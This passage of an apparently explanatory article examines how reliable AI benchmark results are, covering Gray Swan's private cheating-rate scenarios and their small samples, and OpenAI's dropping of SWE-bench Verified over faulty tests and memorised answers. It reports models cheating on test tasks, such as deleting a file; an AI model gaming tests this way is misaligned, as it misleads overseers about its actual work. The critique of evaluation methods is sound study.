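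The large gaps between models are convincing, but the small ones may not be. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, that would be 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single case of cheating. The real number of runs may be larger, but two models a percentage point apart could easily swap ranks if the test were repeated. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that companies cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking borderline cases such as the deleted file. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating predicts worse behaviour when more is at stake. That is plausible, though Apollo's study of early warnings found that results on one set of tests can be a poor predictor of results on another.

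### When the test is wrong

A fixed test can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified gave models 500 real problems from open-source software projects and ran each project's tests on their solutions. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having software engineers remove unsuitable problems, and companies then used it for well over a year to compare their coding models.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. Some tests required a particular implementation detail, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory, so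 a high score partly reflected having seen the answers in training.

The faulty problems OpenAI found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly but had never seen the hidden requirements might therefore score only about 84%. Near that level, further gains could come from memory or lucky guesses as easily as from better programming.

OpenAI changed its measure after seeing about a year and a half of results, including those of its own models. The change was still reasonable, because OpenAI identified specific faults that anyone could check against the problem descriptions, and it stopped using the scores instead of adjusting them in its favour. But it had audited only problems that a model often failed. Such an audit can find tests that are too strict but will mostly miss tests that are too lenient, so correcting only the faults it found would raise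 scores. A random sample of all 500 problems, with passes checked as closely as failures, would have shown how often the tests were too strict and how often they were too lenient.
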